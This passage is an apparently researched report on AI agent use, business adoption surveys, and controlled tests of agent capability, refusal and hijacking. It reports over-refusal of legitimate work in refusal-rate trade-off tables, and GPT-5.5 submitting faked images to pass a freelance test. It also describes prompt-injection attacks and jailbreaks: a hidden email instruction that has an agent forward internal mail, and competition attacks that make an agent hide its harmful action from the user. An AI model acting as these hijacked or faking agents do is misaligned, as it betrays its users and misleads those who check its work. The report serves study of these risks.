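Most turns in Claude Code are still short, with a median of about 45 seconds. But the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling back somewhat. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concluded that models could already handle more independence than people were giving them.

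Codex users have also been delegating bigger tasks. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) used a model to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual users made at least one request worth eight hours or more of human work. By May 2026, 25.6% did. About two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran two agents at once in the week studied, compared with only 11% of OpenAI's staff. At some point, 29% of staff had five or more running at once. The 1% of staff who used agents most ran at least 71 hours of agent work a day, equivalent to about three agents running around the clock.

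OpenAI's employees have unlimited use of the product and work at the company that makes it, so they are a poor guide to the average office, but they may be a better guide to what heavy use looks like as it spreads. Someone running five agents can't watch them all closely, and approving every step would take up most of the time the agents save, so they are left to check the finished work. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) reports some evidence of this from Perplexity, comparing near-identical requests to the company's search product and to its agent, Computer. The agent worked alone for 26 minutes per session, against 33 seconds for search, and its users' follow-up requests shifted towards checking and extending the result.

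How closely people supervise an agent also depends on how much supervision the product requires. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), ChatGPT Agent stops for approval before sensitive operations, while Comet carries on by itself once the user has started it. Claude Code's approval and interruption rates therefore can't be used to estimate those of browser agents. At work, an employer may set the limits. Most organisations in a survey reported by Salivio (2026), in *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*, still restricted their agents' autonomy.

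The largest gap in these records is agents that run without anyone at the keyboard, for example when a program starts them on a schedule. The study of 400,000 sessions left out this use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity, and Johnston and colleagues excluded it when they measured how long agents ran. These agents probably get the least supervision, and a fraudster with thousands of targets would be likely to run agents this way.

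## Business surveys: how far firms have adopted agents and what enterprise versions change

Developers' logs cover only people who already use agents, so researchers have to survey businesses to learn how many have adopted them. Most surveys measure the use of AI of any kind. About a quarter of US businesses now use AI, but the share using agents is smaller and far less certain.

### AI use in general

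The US Census Bureau asks a rotating sample of businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. In early May, the share that had was 19.8%, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The latest figure is 25.0%, and above 60% for computing and publishing firms, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Lichtenberg adds that "another" 28.2% expect to use AI within six months, but the bureau also asks current users that question, so the two groups probably overlap heavily.

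Census figures from before November 2025 are not comparable with later ones because the bureau changed its question. It used to ask whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and now asks about use in "any of its business functions". A factory whose office staff drafted emails with a chatbot could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), shows that reported use in manufacturing more than doubled between the old series and the new one, a rise of 7.5 percentage points.

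Employees report more use than businesses do. In August 2026, 53% of US employees told the polling company Gallup that they used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. Gallup's page *Artificial Intelligence* also reports that 49% said their employer had integrated AI tools. That figure is a share of employees, so large employers count more than small ones, although Gallup at one point describes it as a share of organisations.

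Executives report the highest rates of AI use. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* reports that 69% of businesses used AI, and 78% of those in the United States, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior managers in four countries.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each survey counts. In a hypothetical economy of ten firms, one has 910 staff and the other nine have ten each. Only the large firm uses AI, and 300 of its staff use it themselves. Then 10% of firms use AI, 91% of people work for a firm that does, and 30% of people use it. In the real US economy, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of the workers. Allen explains that the 78% figure is weighted by employment, so it resembles the 91% in the example.

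But weighting explains only part of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) also weighted the Census answers by employment. This raised the share from 18% to 32% for a period that overlapped with the executives' survey, leaving a gap of 46 points. Allen suggests that people who answer the Census survey may still think it refers to substantial uses of AI, that some of them don't know what their colleagues do, and that senior managers may feel pressure to report that their firm is using AI. The Census survey also had a low response rate, about 10% during the months that Bonney and colleagues studied.

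None of these figures measures the use of agents. Gallup's total includes people who only use a chatbot twice a year to reword a letter. Frequent users mostly report spending less time searching and writing (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*), and a chatbot is enough to save time on both tasks.

### Agents in particular

The consultancy McKinsey does ask about agents, which it defines as "AI systems based on foundation models that act in the real world" and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow autonomously. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as the language models behind chatbots. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion said they were scaling agents in one or more business functions, up from 27% a year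 earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

"Scaling" is the highest of McKinsey's three stages, after experimenting and piloting, and respondents judge for themselves which stage they have reached. The result also depends on how widely agents must be in use to count. About a fifth of all respondents said they were scaling agents across their organisation, and a similar share said the same of coding agents. The figures for any single function are lower still. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a trade-press summary of the survey, gives 12% for IT, 11% for knowledge management and 3% for manufacturing. A headline figure of 40% can therefore describe many large companies that each use agents in one department.

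McKinsey's respondents are also far from typical. The 1,719 respondents came from 97 nations, and 36% worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI, compared with one in four in the Census Bureau's survey. McKinsey sells advice on AI, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply.

Agents are one kind of AI, so the share of US businesses using them should be below 25%. Among the smaller organisations in McKinsey's survey, about a quarter of those using AI were scaling agents (22% out of roughly 89%). If the same were true of all US businesses that use AI, about 6% of US businesses would be scaling agents. This rough estimate is probably too high, because McKinsey counts an organisation with $900 million in revenue as small, while most US firms have fewer than five employees.

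The word "agent" is also ambiguous in these surveys. In Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), 28.2% of businesses that used AI reported using "virtual agents or chat bots". That category would include a chatbot on a shop's website that answers questions about opening hours but takes no actions. The old Census question also gave "virtual agents" as an example of AI. McKinsey's definition is narrower, but a finance director answering the survey may know only that the supplier calls the product an agent, not whether the model plans its own steps.

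### What an enterprise version adds

An enterprise version often runs the same model as the consumer product. The organisation pays mostly for control over who uses the agent, what it can access and what record it leaves. The firm with the unpaid invoices is again the example, now with 300 staff and an agent that reads customer accounts and sends reminders.

Central administration lets one person set up the agent for everyone and switch it off. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise in August 2023 with an administration console, usage figures and single sign-on, which lets staff log in through their employer's account system. When a clerk leaves the firm, closing her company account also ends her access to the agent. With a personal subscription, she would keep the account and any company data in it.

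Anthropic's enterprise plan for Claude, launched in September 2024, included permissions based on a person's role. With such controls, the invoice firm could let every clerk ask the agent for a draft reminder but let only two managers tell it to write off a debt.

Connectors link the agent to the company's files, mail and other systems. Anthropic's enterprise plan started with one for GitHub, where many firms keep their program code. A well-designed connector follows the user's existing permissions, so the agent can open only what the user could. This protects payroll files only if someone set their permissions correctly. If a folder was shared with the whole company by mistake, an agent searching everything for "late payments" could find it on the first day, while an employee might not come across it for years.

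Anthropic's plan also came with audit logs, which record who did what and when. Their usefulness depends on how detailed they are. If an entry shows only that a clerk started the agent at 10:14, the firm would also need a record of the agent's tool calls to find out which customers the agent emailed.

Retention terms set how long the supplier keeps prompts, files and results, and whether it may use them to train models. OpenAI promised not to train on ChatGPT Enterprise customers' data and let those customers choose how long OpenAI kept it. Deleting records quickly limits what a thief could take, but it destroys evidence. If a firm deletes its records after 30 days and a customer complains after 60, nobody can check what the agent wrote.

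Contracts also settle who pays for some kinds of harm. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers sued for copyright infringement over the output of its Copilot assistants, and to pay any damages, provided they had used the built-in filters. That promise would not help the invoice firm if its agent sent one customer's account to another. Business software suppliers commonly cap what they will pay for other losses, so a company using an agent will probably bear much of the cost of the agent's mistakes.

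### Whether these features speed adoption

In a large company, security staff can block the purchase of software that they can't monitor or switch off, and lawyers can block a purchase that would send client records to a supplier that may train AI models on them. Enterprise versions address both objections. McKinsey's figures are consistent with these versions having helped adoption, because the growth in scaling agents came mostly from large organisations, which are more likely to have a security team and a legal department. But they also have more programmers and more money, and either could explain the growth.

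Firms themselves more often name other obstacles. The UK's statistics office, the ONS, asked businesses in June 2026 what had prevented or delayed their use of AI. Lack of expertise was among the most common answers, given by about 18% of businesses with 100 to 249 employees. Between 7% and 14% cited cost, depending on their size, and fewer cited regulation or employees' concerns. Of businesses with ten or more employees, 41% reported no barrier. These answers concern AI in general, and the published results leave out businesses that had not tried to use it, which could include firms whose lawyers rejected the idea at the start.

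Many businesses start using AI without an enterprise version. The ONS found that free-to-use software was the most common way of adopting AI in manufacturing, in wholesale and retail, and in hotels and restaurants.

Reliability is harder to achieve in agents than in chatbots. *Measuring Agents in Production*, the survey of agents in use at organisations, found that reliability was developers' biggest difficulty. In 68% of cases, the agent took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. A manager can use an administration console to see which agent made an error, but the console does not make the agent more accurate.

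Integration takes work that a supplier can't do alone. In McKinsey's survey, 6% of respondents credited AI with at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit and called its effect significant. Nearly three-quarters of this group had fundamentally redesigned how work was done, compared with a quarter of the other respondents. The group contains only 92 people, and successful companies may have more freedom to reorganise, so the comparison doesn't prove that redesign caused the profit. Gallup found that 49% of employees said their employer had integrated AI, but only 26% said it had communicated a clear plan for doing so.

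Returns are also unclear. In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. About 20% said operating costs had limited their use of AI. The gains may also go to a small share of workers. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38,375 US adults, found that 9% of workers said AI saved them eight or more hours a week, and that these workers accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. A company that buys a licence for everyone could therefore be paying mostly for people who save little time.

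Enterprise features therefore probably affect whether a cautious company allows agents at all more than how much work it then gives them. None of these surveys isolates the effect, which would require comparing similar companies that gained the same controls at different times. A jump in agent use soon after the controls arrived would show that the objections had been holding it back, while a rise in the number of licences alone would mean that something else was.

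### What wider adoption does to misuse

An employee who uses an agent through a company account is easier to hold responsible than an anonymous customer with a prepaid card. The employer knows her name, can inspect the log and can dismiss her. The employer can also see a whole task from request to result, which Anthropic could not do for most of the traffic it sampled.

Logs help only if someone reads them, however. The ONS found that larger businesses, which are the most likely to have paid for monitoring, were much more likely than small ones to be unsure how extensively they used AI and what share of their staff used it. This is only a hint that oversight is weak, because the person answering a statistical survey may not be the person who reads the logs. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the organisations profiting most from AI were also much more likely than others to be working to address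 unauthorised or unintended actions, which leaves many organisations that use agents but are not working on the problem.

#### Broad credentials

Connectors give an agent stored credentials for other systems, and those credentials are valuable to thieves. An invoice agent needs access to every customer's account, while a human clerk might need only the 40 accounts she handles. In August 2025 thieves stole access tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams, and used them to copy data from hundreds of companies' accounts with the software supplier Salesforce. The tokens worked without the agent, so the thieves did not have to deceive it.

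A company can reduce this risk by giving the agent narrower access, issuing keys that expire after each job and keeping separate agents for separate tasks. All of these make the agent less convenient. For example, an agent that has access to invoices but not email can't read a customer's message saying that payment is on its way.

#### Insider misuse

Ordinary permissions do little against an employee who misuses access she is supposed to have. Suppose a saleswoman is about to join a competitor and asks the company's agent to summarise what every customer pays. She is entitled to open each record, so the permissions don't block the request. Without the agent, she might have needed a week to copy the records, and a colleague might have noticed. The agent makes the theft quicker but also leaves a record of an unusual request, which helps if the company checks for such requests before she leaves.

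Surveys provide little evidence of how often employees misuse agents. McKinsey's risk category combines "unauthorized or unintended" actions, so it doesn't distinguish a dishonest employee from an agent that exceeds its instructions. Companies also have reasons to deal with employee misuse quietly.

In one published example from 2025, Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, ordering stock and setting prices. Its customers, mainly Anthropic employees, talked it into giving them discount codes and some free goods, and the shop lost money. The employees were mostly being playful and knew it was an experiment, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how honest staff are elsewhere. But the example shows that people inside a company can exploit an agent by persuasion alone when the agent is able to give things away.

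#### Unapproved tools

Staff also use AI that their employer never chose, a practice often called "shadow AI". Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that 15% of employees regularly used generative AI on company devices, and that 72% of these users had signed up with a non-company email address. The employer can't close such an account when the employee leaves, and its logs may record only a visit to a website.

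Comparisons between workers and firms support the same conclusion, but less strongly. In the UK, 55% of employees told the ONS that they used AI for work or education, while 35% of businesses with ten or more staff reported using it. The first figure includes the self-employed and people studying in their own time, and it gives large employers more weight, for the reason given earlier. The Census data allow a closer comparison because the same firms answered both questions. Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* concludes that workers sometimes use AI without formal adoption by the firm. This doesn't always break company rules, since many small firms have no rule on AI use.

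Surveys of managers can miss shadow AI, which is employees' use of tools their employer hasn't approved. For *AI Adoption Research*, interviewers for the UK's technology department (DSIT) telephoned 3,500 businesses and asked for the person responsible for technology. The department acknowledges that this method gives no insight into shadow AI. Employees can also be unaware of what their employer provides. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) found that one in five US employees didn't know whether their organisation had integrated AI tools. Employees who don't know that an approved tool exists are likely to use their own.

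Allen doubts that shadow AI still explains much of the difference between surveys of workers and surveys of firms, now that so many executives report using AI, but he considers it a real problem for organisations. Agents make it more serious. An employee who pastes a contract into a personal chatbot discloses one document, but a personal agent connected to her work mailbox may be able to read years of correspondence and write to clients in her name. An approved enterprise version that is just as good could reduce shadow use. Companies could measure the effect by counting visits to personal AI accounts before and after they introduce one.

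### Agents that buy and pay

Purchasing by agents combines most of these problems, because the agent has access to a company's money as well as its data. It is still rare. Bonney and colleagues list sourcing, which covers finding and buying supplies, among the business functions least likely to use AI of any kind.

Suppose the invoice firm lets an agent reorder office supplies from approved suppliers, with a limit of $500 per order. Twenty bad orders could still cost $10,000, so the firm also needs a monthly limit. An employee who controls both the agent's instructions and the list of suppliers could add a company owned by a friend. Accountants have long guarded against this by having one person approve suppliers and another place orders. An agent that does both jobs removes that check unless the firm restores it.

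Consumers have been cautious too. The polling company YouGov found them wary of letting agents control their spending. Users of Perplexity's browser, Comet, ask its agent to shop, but few people use Perplexity's products. In an Ipsos (2026) poll of the US public for Epoch AI, only 41 respondents had used Perplexity, too few for Ipsos to report what share had used Comet.

Requiring confirmation before a purchase, as Operator did, leaves evidence of what the buyer agreed to in case she later says the agent bought the wrong thing. A company that places hundreds of small orders a week might require approval only for large orders or orders to a new supplier, but a dishonest employee who knows the size threshold can keep orders below it.

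## Controlled tests: what agents can complete and which harmful tasks they refuse

Usage records and surveys cover what people have already done with agents. Researchers use controlled tests to learn what an agent would do if someone asked it to cause harm. Some tests measure whether the agent can complete a task, and others measure whether it refuses a harmful one. The two kinds of result need to be read together, because refusing prevents little harm if the agent would have failed anyway, and complying does more damage the more capable the agent is.

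### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent can finish a whole paid job by itself. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI introduced it in October 2025. It consists of 240 real projects from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork, in 23 fields including architecture, video animation and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. The agent gets the client's instructions and files. Human judges then compare its work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

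At the launch, judges accepted 2.5% of the best agent's work. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best score, 16.1%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Better models explain only part of this rise. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article on the July results by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the newer agents also had better scaffolding, in which a second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for the other models. US export controls interrupted its run after 218 of the 240 projects, but even if it had failed the other 22, it would still have had the highest score, at 14.6%.

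These figures allow a rough check of the argument that agents make labour cheap. The 240 projects were worth about $144,000, an average of $600 each. If every attempt had cost the full $150, an accepted project would have cost about $930 at July's success rate, more than the freelancer charged, and about $360 at a rate of 41.3%. The real costs may have been lower, since $150 was only a limit, but somebody would also have to separate the good work from the bad.

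That checking is hard to automate. AI judges tried by the Center for AI Safety overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of nearly three and Opus 4.8 by a factor of about two and a half. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of its 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model itself.

None of the projects is a crime, so the index measures general ability. Some misuse will require more than that, and some less. A fraudulent website only has to convince a few visitors, whereas a spy has to avoid detection for months. The index also tests one job at a time, while a long criminal operation may be more like holding down a position. The best models still fell short of an employee in Hong's test, which suggests that holding down a position is harder than finishing separate jobs.

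### A simulated influence campaign

Anthropic has a test closer to a long operation, which measures whether a model could run a covert political campaign on social media from start to finish. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a version in which the agent works in a simulation of several social platforms, where it can open accounts, post, read replies and track results over several weeks. The simulated platforms ban accounts and limit posting, as real ones do, and the operator may change the campaign's goal halfway through. In one scenario the operator wants to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and in the other the operator wants to inflame divisions between groups within a country.

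Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at the hardest level and reported the median score out of 32. To measure ability, it used helpful-only versions of the models, which have less training to refuse harmful requests. Opus 5 scored 23.5 on the voting scenario and 26.0 on the divisions scenario, slightly ahead of the older Opus 4.8 (21.0 and 24.0). The released version of Opus 5 refused to take part in either scenario.

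A score of 26 out of 32 reflects how well the agent carried out a simulated campaign, not how much of a real one it could complete. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 would still need substantial human direction for many steps. This is reassuring about fully autonomous campaigns, but less so about a small team willing to direct the agent and have it do the rest. The test doesn't measure how much labour such a team would save.

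Scores rose quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, reports scores of 29.5 and 28.5 for a helpful-only Mythos 5.1, compared with 24.0 and 23.5 for Mythos 5. These scores fall in the range that Anthropic associates with the higher of its two danger thresholds for manipulation. A model reaches that threshold if it can run a deceptive operation from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and also build relationships with its targets, exploit their trust and change their beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

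Anthropic called the result inconclusive. The scores were so near the maximum that the test could no longer distinguish a model just below the threshold from one above it. Claude models also simulated the targets, so nobody knows whether the same posts would have persuaded people. These objections are fair, but they aren't evidence that the model is below the threshold. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 placed the helpful-only version of that model between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

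The released version of Mythos 5.1 also refused the campaigns. The helpful-only scores therefore matter mainly if someone defeats a released model's refusals, or if an equally capable model is available without refusals, which could happen through open-weight models.

### Breaking into computers

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are networks of computers built for practice attacks. In a December 2025 review of its work, it reported that models could complete apprentice-level security tasks about 50% of the time, up from about 10% in early 2024. In 2025 it also tested the first model able to complete tasks that usually require more than ten years of human experience.

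The institute tested Opus 5 on a cyber range before its release, and Anthropic ran five cyber tests of its own. Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 and worse than Mythos 5. It had improved at finding software flaws but was still well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. This difference matters for the skill argument because a beginner who learns of a flaw still has to exploit it to break in.

Mythos 5.1 beat Opus 5 on almost every cyber test that Anthropic reported, but Anthropic soon found that Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the Opus 5.5 report. Anthropic saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop new kinds of attack.

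Anthropic gives Mythos 5.1 only to organisations and individuals it has vetted. Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, is the same model with stricter safeguards. Its refusals and automated blocks are therefore all that keep the general public from using the full cyber ability of Mythos 5.1.

### AgentHarm and SafeArena

In October 2024, researchers from the security company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute published *AgentHarm*, an early test of whether agents refuse harmful work (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024). It has 110 harmful tasks, ten in each of 11 categories, including fraud, harassment, drugs and terrorism. Variants with fewer details or with a hint bring the total to 440. Each task takes several steps, and the agent usually needs the result of one step for the next.

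The tools are simulated. The email tool sends nothing, and the search tool returns results the researchers prepared. Each harmful task also has a harmless counterpart on the same subject. In one pair, the user wants to order a forged passport in the harmful task and report a lost passport to a consulate in the harmless one. If an agent completes the harmless task but not the harmful one, it is probably refusing the harmful task rather than unable to do it.

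The researchers reported a refusal rate and a harm score. An agent earns points toward the harm score for each part of the task it gets right, such as writing to the correct address. An agent that accepts every task but does them badly therefore has both a low refusal rate and a low harm score. The researchers checked every message for refusals, because agents sometimes refuse only after making several tool calls.

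The models of the time differed widely. Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of the tasks and had a harm score of 82.2%. GPT-4o refused 48.9% and scored 48.4%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% and scored 13.5%. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, refused the most, at 88.3%, but that figure is less reassuring because anyone can download the model and retrain it to refuse less.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also tried a jailbreak, a text designed to stop a model from refusing requests, which they adapted slightly from one that had worked on chatbots. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate fell to 16.7% and GPT-4o's to 13.6%. Some jailbreaks limit the harm a model can do by making it less capable, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 82% on the tasks it no longer refused, the same as on the harmless ones.

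A basic instruction to refuse harmful requests helped some models much more than others. It raised GPT-4o's refusal rate from 48.9% to 82.6%, but Mistral Large 2 still refused only about a third of the tasks. A company considering such an instruction would also want to know how many legitimate tasks it blocked.

*SafeArena* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 250 harmful and 250 harmless tasks in working copies of websites, including a shop and a discussion forum. An agent built on GPT-4o completed 34.7% of the harmful tasks, and one built on Qwen-2, an open-weight model from Alibaba, completed 27.3%. These figures count only completed tasks, so the agents probably accepted other harmful tasks but failed to finish them.

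All of these models are now obsolete, and some were limited by their lack of skill. In AgentHarm, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo often made up details that it should have looked up, and was worse than GPT-4o at recovering when this caused an error. A criminal would have had to finish much of the work himself. Agents have since improved so much that a 10% chance of accepting a harmful request is more dangerous in a 2026 model than in a 2024 one.

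### Refusal rates in 2026

Anthropic publishes results for two refusal tests with each major model. In the first, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, gets 61 malicious prompts, such as requests for malware or for software to monitor someone secretly, and 61 permitted prompts that might look suspicious, such as requests to test a website for weaknesses. The agent gets each prompt ten times, for 610 runs of each kind.

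In July 2026, Opus 5 refused 89.00% of the malicious runs and completed 99.82% of the permitted ones. Sonnet 5, from a different model line, refused more of the malicious runs (92.37%) but completed fewer of the permitted ones (91.55%).

In the second test, the agent operates a computer through its screen or command line. The 112 tasks, all harmful, involve collecting data on people without authorisation, producing or spreading harmful content, and large-scale abuse. Opus 5 refused 93.75% of them, compared with 81.70% for Opus 4.8 and 84.68% for Sonnet 5. Most of its improvement over Opus 4.8 came from tasks about compiling information to target private individuals or producing fraudulent documents.

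Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71% of the same computer tasks in September, according to Anthropic, so Opus 5 still had a clearly higher refusal rate on that test. On the updated coding test in the same report, Mythos 5.1 refused more malicious runs than Opus 5 (90.3% compared with 83.6%). A single refusal rate would hide that a model can refuse one kind of harmful task more often than another.

All these figures come from one developer testing its own models on its own prompts, so they can't show whether Claude refuses more than OpenAI's or Google's models. AgentHarm compared different developers' models on the same tasks. It would be useful to run each developer's current models on its private tasks, which the researchers held back so that no developer could train on them.

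### The cost of refusing more

This table gives each percentage as a number of runs out of 610, rounded to the nearest run. The counts make it easier to see the trade-off between refusing harmful tasks and refusing legitimate ones.

| Model | Malicious runs not refused, July | Permitted runs failed, July | Malicious runs not refused, September | Permitted runs failed, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
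| Opus 5 | 67 | 1 | 100 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 47 | 52 | 57 | 19 |
| Mythos 5 | 59 | 2 | 57 | 6 |
| Mythos 5.1 | not tested | not tested | 59 | 10 |

In July, Sonnet 5 let through about 20 fewer malicious runs than Opus 5 but failed about 50 more permitted ones, or two to three for each extra malicious run it refused. In September, it let through about 43 fewer malicious runs and failed about 17 more permitted ones, which makes the trade-off look much better.

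Anthropic attributes such shifts in older models' scores to updates to the test, which lowered Opus 5's refusal rate by more than five percentage points between the two reports. A new model's score is therefore comparable only with others in the same report. Even within a report, small gaps between models mean little. If a model tends to give the same result on all ten runs of a prompt, the 610 runs are closer to 61 independent observations, and a refusal rate of 89% has a standard error of about four points.

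The table also shows that the trade-off isn't fixed. In September, Mythos 5 let through as few malicious runs as Sonnet 5 and failed only six permitted ones. It seems to have been better at telling the two kinds of request apart. A model that simply becomes more suspicious refuses more of both, which is roughly what Sonnet 5 did. Anthropic reported that it refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. By contrast, Opus 5.5 helped with permitted security tasks most often and refused malicious ones least often of the models Anthropic compared.

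The better balance depends on how common malicious requests are. The test has equal numbers of malicious and legitimate requests, but real traffic almost certainly doesn't. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 security requests are malicious. At September's rates, Opus 5 would accept about 16 of those 100 and fail about 30 of the 9,900 legitimate requests. Sonnet 5 would accept about 9 and fail about 307. Sonnet 5 would therefore stop about seven more malicious requests than Opus 5 but fail about 277 more legitimate ones, or about 40 for each extra malicious request it stopped.

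That trade-off could still be worthwhile if one of the seven requests would have led to a hospital being shut down, but not if all seven came from people who could have found the same help elsewhere. Refusal rates can't settle this because they count every request equally and don't measure uplift, which is how much the agent's help adds to what people could do without it.

A developer can also reduce the conflict by choosing more carefully what to forbid. From Opus 5 onwards, Anthropic let all users search for flaws in source code, which programmers write. For Opus 5, it still blocked searches in compiled programs, which computers run. People defending their own software normally have its source code, while attackers often have only the compiled version. The rule will sometimes be wrong, because defenders may need to examine a product whose maker keeps the source code secret, and attackers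 can read open-source code too.

### What the tests leave out

Simulated tools make a test safe to run, but they also make the tasks easier. A real bank may freeze a suspicious payment, and a real recipient may report an email. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe their tasks as proxies for harm and caution that completing them doesn't show a dangerous ability. An agent might also notice that its surroundings are artificial and behave differently than it would with real customers.

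Most of the harmful requests in these tests are openly harmful. AgentHarm deliberately left out dual-use tasks, and Anthropic's coding test used prompts already sorted into malicious and permitted. Outside a test, a thief can claim to be a security tester. Mythos 5.1 was better than Opus 5 at refusing malicious coding requests, but in a separate audit of its models' behaviour, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. So a high refusal rate on openly harmful prompts is a poor guide to how a model will respond to a plausible lie.

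A harmful project can also be split into parts that each look innocent. AgentHarm doesn't test for this, because it gives the agent a single request with no follow-up. Anthropic's tests of election-related requests give some idea of the problem's size, although they use conversation instead of tools. Opus 5 declined all 300 harmful requests when they were sent singly, but responded appropriately in only 91% of 120 longer conversations. It did recognise the risk in some harmless-looking requests. When a user asked for reactions to a debate in the voices of several invented people, it declined because the reactions could serve as templates for fake grassroots support, though a novelist might have had a good reason to ask. If the parts arrive in separate sessions, the model may have no way to connect them, and detecting the project then requires monitoring the account.

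Refusals can be incomplete. In one of the election conversations, a user repeatedly asked for a list of supporters with made-up identities. Mythos 5.1 kept declining, but while doing so it described how someone could put such a list together, which Anthropic acknowledged could make the task easier. A test that records only whether the model refused would count this as a success.

Anthropic ran both of its refusal tests without the additional safeguards in its products. These include classifiers, which are separate automated checks that can block requests the model would have accepted. A criminal using Claude Code would therefore probably succeed less often than the table suggests, but honest users would fail more often too. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers and says they will block some harmless work while it tries to make them more accurate. Mythos 5.1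 failed ten permitted runs even without classifiers, and a security firm using Fable 5.1 has to deal with those as well.

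## Controlled tests: agents hijacked through the content they read

In hijacking tests, the harmful request comes from an email, file or web page that the agent reads, not from the user as in the refusal tests. The results depend heavily on how hard the attacker tries. Tests of Claude Opus 5 have produced attack success rates from under 1% to 91%.

### Why reading is risky for an agent that can act

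Suppose an office worker asks her agent to summarise the morning's email. One message looks like a newsletter but contains a hidden instruction for the agent to forward recent internal messages to an outside address. The scaffolding fetches the newsletter and adds it to the text the model works from, next to the worker's request. If the model treats the hidden instruction like the worker's own, it uses the email tool to send the messages from her account.

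A mail program displays an email without following any instructions in it, but a language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text. Developers train models to put the user's wishes ahead of anything written in a document, but this learned habit sometimes fails. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that hijacking may therefore never be fully solved within the model, according to Superalign. OpenAI also said in December 2025 that a full solution may never come, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

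The damage depends on what the agent can do. An agent that can only read might give the worker a misleading summary, while one that can also open private files and send email can leak them. The attacker doesn't need to choose a victim. Anthropic points out that the same email, sent to a thousand inboxes, could hijack every agent that summarises it.

### The public competition

Gray Swan, the security company that helped to build AgentHarm, held a three-week public hijacking competition with $40,000 in prizes. AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute sponsored it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, in which agents used business tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In each scenario, the participant could write only one piece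 of the content the agent would read, such as an email or a comment in a file.

To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and give no sign of it in its final answer to the user. In one scenario, the user asked about urgent emails, and the attacker had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user would have seen an ordinary summary and missed the deadline. Concealment matters because people tend to read an agent's final answer and skip the long log of its actions.

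Participants made 271,588 hijacking attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly harder to hijack. Some general strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several developers, so the weakness is not specific to one company's training.

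The ranking of models is rough. Most ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and two others ran with it on. A few skilled participants also strongly influenced the results.

Participants could read the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action the agent had to take, advantages that a real attacker would often lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper limit on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn. That seems too strong, because many participants were presumably less persistent than a professional criminal, and a thief may not care whether the victim notices after the files are stolen.

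### Fifteen attempts at each model

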